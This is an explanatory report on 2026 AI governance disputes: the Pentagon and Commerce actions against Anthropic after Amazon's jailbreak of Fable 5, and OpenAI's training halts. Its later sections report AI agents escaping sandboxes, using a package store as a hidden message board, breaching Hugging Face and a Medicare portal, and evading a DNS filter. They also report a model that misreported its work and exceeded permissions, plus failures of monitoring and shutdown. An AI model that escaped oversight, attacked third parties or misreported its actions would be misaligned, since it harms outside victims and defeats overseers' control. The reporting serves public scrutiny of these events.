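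The difference in wording explains much of the split, and the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the older statute. But the courts also read the same events differently. Lin saw the continued negotiations as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the department was not punishing speech, because it was still willing to deal with an outspoken company, and concluded that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term had caused the ban. The refusal clearly mattered, since Hegseth had made accepting the term the condition of his ultimatum. But Michael's memo cites Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust, so the company's speech probably played some part too.

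They also disagreed about the missing hearing. The majority considered the procedural failures harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from Anthropic's petition. Lin answered a similar argument by saying that better information might still change the mind of a secretary committed to his course. Her view gives officials a better incentive, because excusing a hearing whenever an official has made up his mind lets the officials who most need to hear the other side skip it.

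### The position in December 2026

Anthropic has won the case about section 3252, but the designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the department can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's judgment protects the company from the wider bans, which covered all federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business. The original 180 days ran out at the start of September, and on 11 September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government had meanwhile moved closer to the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with it on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

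The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could affect companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. According to National Law Review, an agency could now label a software supplier a risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. For an AI company, the ability to withdraw a model or limit what it does is also a safety measure. A developer that wants government work may now have a reason to give up some of that control, or at least to say less about it.

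Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No news outlet had reported a decision by 5 December.

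## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline, June 2026

Hegseth's orders left Anthropic free to sell Claude to ordinary customers. But on Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a private letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. He sent it only about a day after the warning that prompted it. No American official had used export controls against a commercial AI model before. Within five hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from every customer in the world. Lutnick lifted the last of the controls 18 days later.

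### A voluntary review and a list of 111

Anthropic released the first Mythos model in April. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company at first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Companies and governments abroad soon wanted access too.

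The Trump administration could not settle how much control it wanted over such models. Trump first postponed an order on voluntary reporting, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer show the government a new model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and lets officials help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Officials had until 1 August to design this system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling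 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so no review process existed when Anthropic released its next models a week after Trump signed the order.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, which critics later held against the administration. This means that the section created no such power, but it left in place the powers that departments already had under other laws, which a later clause preserves. Officials and reporters have often described it, inaccurately, as a ban on licensing. Lutnick's letter ten days later went against the spirit of the order but probably did not breach it.

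By then officials distrusted Anthropic over Mythos. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a republished Washington Post story, gives the account of two White House officials. They said Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, and officials had approved the list. The company later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and it took days to name them, they said. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this, saying the company had not withheld the partner's name and had quickly cut off its access. Some news reports identified the partner as SK Telecom, which denied any basis for linking it to China.

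The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls at this point, according to one of the officials, while others in the administration thought that step was too drastic. Anthropic says it first heard a threat of export controls on 12 June. Both statements can be true, because officials may have discussed controls for weeks without telling the company.

### The release and the warning

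Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for dangerous help with hacking. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic's teams and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

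On 10 June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay asking for much stronger regulation. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed requiring a qualified third party to test the largest ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The power would be limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

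Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government on Thursday 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who say this happened almost by accident. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's. Politico's source said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

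### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios. Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others to agree on a response. An official said the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability, according to *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, a Hindustan Times article that retells Politico's reporting.

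After the meeting, officials tried to reach Amodei. People close to Anthropic say the first attempt came at around noon Eastern time and that he joined a call about 75 minutes later. They also say that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei had three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that did not switch off Fable's safeguards in general. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. White House officials decided to ask President Trump to authorise export controls. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

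Almost every account of that afternoon comes from an anonymous official or someone on Anthropic's side, and the accounts differ on most of the important points.

| | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | Officials spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate | Officials announced a 90-minute deadline and asked for nothing else |
| Reaching Amodei | His staff said he was at a wellness retreat | "Absolutely false", and the company offered other executives while he was unavailable |
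| The evidence | A report from a trusted partner, which the NSA had checked | A spoken description, with no details of the threat |
| The flaw | A serious jailbreak of a model with dangerous abilities | A narrow bypass that exposed minor, known flaws |
| The company's attitude | Overconfident, and slow to send experts | Willing to talk, and in virtual meetings with officials all weekend |

The clock times narrow the first disagreement. More than five hours passed between noon and the letter, so officials could honestly speak of hours. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived, which suggests that talks continued after the deadline. Neither side disputes that officials wanted Fable fixed or withdrawn before they used export controls, or that Anthropic kept it running until the letter came. A source familiar with the government's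 thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had paused access. In hindsight, a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than the order did. But the company would have been withdrawing a product over a threat that, by its account, nobody would describe.

Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, mainly because he was worried about attacks on banks, but the Treasury has no power over exports. Lutnick had played little part in the debate until the others needed a power his department held. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is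 informed" letter. Several senior people took part in the White House meeting, but apparently none of them was responsible for checking whether the export rules covered the case.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick did not say in the letter why he thought the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made the government's case on social media. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

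Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were few, minor and already known. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail and disclosed, as the first statement had not, that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

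Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon and the government both have the report, and neither has publicly contradicted the result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders of a system normally ask. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

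These tests show that what Amazon got out of Fable was available elsewhere, but they do not rule out that someone could have got more out of it with the same technique. Anthropic says that it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique bypassed the block only for requests within that margin. An official with a day to decide could not have verified this, and might reasonably have feared that the first bypass would lead to a worse one. Even so, the stated reason for singling out Anthropic does not fit the evidence very well. An official told Axios that other companies' models were no threat because they were below the level of Mythos, but what the jailbreak had produced was also below that level.

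### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's order covered every "foreign person" anywhere. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The order applied to customers in London, to a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic did not know which of its users these were. People sign up with an email address, and the company can see roughly where they connect from, but a virtual private network can disguise this. Location would not have been enough anyway. A critical commentary from the R Street Institute said, "You cannot geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office." The licence requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of criminal as well as civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter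 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could be sure of obeying that evening only by switching both models off.

The explanation is stronger for Fable than for Mythos 5, which had gone to a small number of known organisations. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, which he could presumably have done in the first letter. Because he didn't, security teams using Mythos 5 to repair important software also lost access.

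### Is using a model an export?

BIS applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through regulations. Normally it lists items publicly and specifies which destinations require a licence, but an "is informed" letter goes to one company in confidence. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Unlike exported chips, which leave the country, Fable's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled while users sent questions and received answers.

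The first problem is what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the models' answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit best because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would have covered only some of Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards. The answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary for making or using something the rules already control, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name, not on any type of answer.

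That leaves access, but the department's own past guidance is against treating access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting people use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. The deemed export rule does not obviously help the department, because it covers only a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release.

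The department could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's knowledge through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover compiled programs. The comparison is a good one, but it is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

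Lutnick cited two grounds for requiring a licence. The first was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require one where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that fear, but they found no precedent for using the section against all foreigners. The second ground was a provision of the 2018 act on interim controls for emerging technologies. Ted Lieu, sponsor of the AI kill-switch bill, was one of four House members, two from each party, who asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the provision's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

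In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Lawyers grew more sceptical once they knew what was in the letter. On 15 June, before Bloomberg published it, Rozenshtein called its legal basis plausible on its face. By 18 June, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was telling Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore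 did not settle whether the order was lawful. Officials can still say that the power exists, and a company that receives another such letter will have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington on Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. One White House official told the Washington Post about a second condition, that Anthropic account for everyone who had received Mythos. This condition was unrelated to Amazon's jailbreak, which suggests that officials were also using the order to settle the older dispute about the list.

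On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Tech Policy Press, it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model. Fable stayed offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

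Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter, which DW described from a copy seen by Reuters, he referred to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

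Anthropic published its own, longer commitments. It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, assign staff to help test them, and supply computing power for government research. Much of this resembles the review that Executive Order 14409 describes as voluntary. Anthropic had already been doing some of it for nearly two years and says it supports such testing, so it may have given up little. But it made the commitments while the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market, and the promise about future models covers much more than the flaw that set off the dispute.

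The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is, since no such scale existed on 12 June. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn to use it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first of these criteria.

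### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

While Fable was offline, the White House restricted a second company's model without using any legal power. Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. The government had never before asked an American company to limit a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this to become the normal way of releasing models (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

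The limits lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July. A White House official then denied that the administration had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release. That is legally correct but hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, or with Lutnick's post a week earlier, in which he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

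A delay like this is much easier on the public than a recall, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But a request leaves no order to challenge in court, and no official has to sign it or give reasons. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen a US order take Anthropic's models offline. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

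### Was the order justified?

The administration's defence is that it acted quickly and reluctantly against a danger it had good reason to take seriously, and reversed the decision once Anthropic had made repairs. Sacks said officials hoped from the start to see Fable back on sale. If the jailbreak had given anyone with an account the full abilities of Mythos, waiting for a complete investigation would have been reckless. Officials also had no other obvious way to make the company act that night.

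Officials caused some of the hurry themselves, however. The agencies that favoured export controls had been arguing for them for weeks, and the government knew the release date. Officials could have used that time to agree on what would count as a dangerous jailbreak and to draft a narrower order, or they could have asked Anthropic to hold Fable back, as they later asked OpenAI. BIS could also use its temporary category for newly controlled items to publish technical limits that apply to every developer, as Mayer Brown suggests. The House members had to ask Lutnick what standard he had applied, what would satisfy him, and who could restore access, and he had set no end date. An order that expired after a week unless officials produced their evidence would have given the same protection on the first night.

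Critics have also objected to the source of the warning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells AI services. Two weeks later, its Bedrock platform became one of the services through which approved customers could use GPT-5.6. On balance, the investment makes Jassy more believable, since he was putting his own company's money at risk. The officials' reliance on a single report is a bigger worry. The NSA checked the report, but it had already been pressing for export controls, so its agreement was weaker evidence than a neutral reviewer's would have been. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. When the committee asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought well of the safeguards.

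It is harder to say how much hostility towards Anthropic influenced the order. The company was already suing over its designation as a supply-chain risk, Sacks had previously accused it of fear-mongering, and Hegseth celebrated the order in public. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The White House also restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, which supports his denial, since Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit that month. But Anthropic was threatened with prosecution, while OpenAI received a request. This may be because OpenAI agreed to the limits and had not yet released its model. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the government was waging a legal campaign against one company or being extremely cautious about national security.

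The order was reversible for the two models but not in its effects abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for technology could find itself "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week before the order, Trump had told American security agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable an AI system they depend on, but his officials then made Anthropic disable systems that allied governments depended on. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, describes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* how strict controls on satellites, encryption and chip-making machines pushed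 foreign buyers towards other suppliers. He doesn't think loose controls work either, because sensitive technology then leaks to China and Russia.

On the public evidence, the order looks like a false alarm. Weaker models could do what the jailbreak had made Fable do, and the government let Fable return after a modest change to its safeguards. Secret evidence could change that judgement, particularly if officials knew of a Chinese group using the jailbreak, but it would be strange for them not to tell Anthropic about the group when they wanted it to fix the problem. Under the law Amodei had proposed two days earlier, a qualified outside tester would have had to assess the risk before the government could block the model. Before Fable went offline, the tester could have run Amazon's prompts on other public models, a check Anthropic later used in its defence.

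## OpenAI's training halts of 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its own work between July and September 2026. Its staff kept the logs and ran the machines, so they had much better access to evidence than the Commerce officials who had to judge Fable from another company's report. They still took nine days to notice that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers. The published record does not name who ordered any of the halts.

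### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

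The sandboxes' shared weak point was Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network that agents used to install software and that could itself reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training runs began to use it as a message board in May, and how they got it to send requests to the internet for them. In July, agents that were stuck on ExploitGym looked for the answers online. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them, found login credentials already exposed on the web, and combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

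No one had told the agents to attack a real company. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Many agents already had the answer but carried on because they expected the grader to check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough dates to compare what the agents did with what the company's staff did.

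| Date | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | Did not detect it |
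| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 16–17 July | | Learned from Hugging Face's public notice that someone had attacked it, and asked, as a customer, about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | Linked the two attacks and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

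OpenAI quickly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, within about a day of discovering it, but detection was slow and partly lucky. The alert on 19 July came from activity by the agents inside OpenAI's own network that had not contributed to the break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, they might have gone unnoticed for longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

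Other victims waited much longer to be told. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another delay. OpenAI said this was because neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

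The best chance to prevent the break-in came on 27 June, two weeks before it happened. The on-call responders had traced a suspicious network scan to ExploitGym, and they knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into other systems. They advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have seen the activity as normal for a hacking test.

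When Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one team had seen part of the activity in May and the June responders had seen more. They fixed the flaws they found and let the tests resume. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises the word "could". The dates support "should", at least for June, when someone who knew the relevant facts considered stopping the run and advised against it.

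### Nine days to find every copy

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and blocked ExploitGym from running. Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July the company believed it had stopped all work involving that family of models and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another saved version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

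OpenAI had full control of its machines and strong reason to hurry, yet it needed nine days to find everything it meant to stop. An outside official who orders a halt should not assume that it is complete because the company says so on the first night. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can find and halt test runs across the company by type of agent or task.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI also stopped work that had no direct connection with the break-in. Immediately after the incident, it paused all work on its research computers in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed another pause, lasting two weeks, in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release.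 Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) summarised this as a pause in "frontier training efforts", which is broader than what OpenAI described. The company continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to gather evidence about the large run, and announced no pause in pretraining. Some work on Astra, its next model, also continued on computers that met new security rules, and safety research had priority for moving to those computers.

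Astra was the second reason for slowing down. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. Altman said the company paused training because the models' abilities had advanced quickly and it had promised to intervene if they outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

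OpenAI's conditions for restarting were easier to check for ordinary research than for its largest run. For ordinary research, the company required stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring of every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. An engineer can check whether a run meets those rules. For the largest run, the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" but did not say how much would be enough, so whoever decided could restart it whenever they felt satisfied.

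The slowdown was expensive. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But the slowdown did not delay Astra for long, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

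### The halt of 20 September

The next incident was much smaller. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its searches returned nothing useful, it tried and failed to reach other search engines. It then guessed that the task came from a public test called BrowseComp and looked for the answer in the test's data, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Next it found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot a trial question about France and then 18 requests for help.

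This time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and engineers did not stop the run by hand until about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, they took about five times as long as allowed. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had already stopped the run, which is a common danger when a person is the backup for a machine.

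OpenAI stopped the affected run, then extended the halt to all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had good reason to respond so drastically to 19 messages to a chatbot. Its safety case, the argument that the work was safe enough to continue, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's admission that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls". Other runs may have relied on the same filter, so stopping only the affected one could have left them exposed.

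OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September. It applied to internal work, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running, according to the Beijing business daily 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Staff could presumably also keep using the best models without tools.

OpenAI said that before restarting it would confirm that the gap was closed and test its defences further. A spokesperson told Axios that the company also wanted "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place". OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. These results are strong evidence that the halt responded to a real danger, even though the incident that led to it did little harm.

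OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, but abandoned the training run in which the incident happened. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's conclusion that testers had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed by the monitors. Routes that are difficult to use, or easy to use but visible to the monitors, could still exist. The standard may be sensible, since nobody can prove that a complex network has no holes, but OpenAI chose it, ran the tests and judged the result itself. The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October.

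The 11 days run from 20 September, when engineers stopped the first run. OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently" decided on the wider halt, so most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while that halt was still in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the reasons to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model improved on its predecessor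 in other ways, such as writing better and handling complex jobs on its own, and that OpenAI considered the decision separate from the training halt.

OpenAI cancelled the model and set no conditions for releasing it later. But it kept the base model, the product of pretraining and the most expensive part of the work, for future versions of GPT-6. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to find the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale.

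The tests Jain described directly measured the behaviour at issue, so the decision was based on better evidence than most of the others in 2026.

### Who decided?

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its August posts and again in its published explanation of the September halt. Altman publicly defended the August pause and Jain explained the cancelled release, but neither identified who made the decision. The rules now make the safety, security and research staff on call responsible for the smallest stops, and they suggest who decides on larger ones.

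The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and their safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership. The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review these decisions, and the board could reverse them. If OpenAI followed these rules, Altman or a delegate ordered the August and September halts.

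That edition also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August broadly fits this requirement, since much of the work stayed paused until it could move to computers that met the new security rules. But OpenAI writes the safeguards and judges when it has met them, so it can end such a halt as soon as it likes.

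The board committee was told about at least some of what happened in July. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new restrictions and their effects, and that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. OpenAI's August posts give no sign that the committee approved the training pause or the restarts. Press accounts of the September halt and the cancelled release do not mention the committee.

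On paper, the committee has powers well beyond receiving briefings. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the plan. Those undertakings allow the committee to require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit it. This power clearly covers the decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and to cancel GPT-6.1. It less clearly covers a training run or a test inside the company, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

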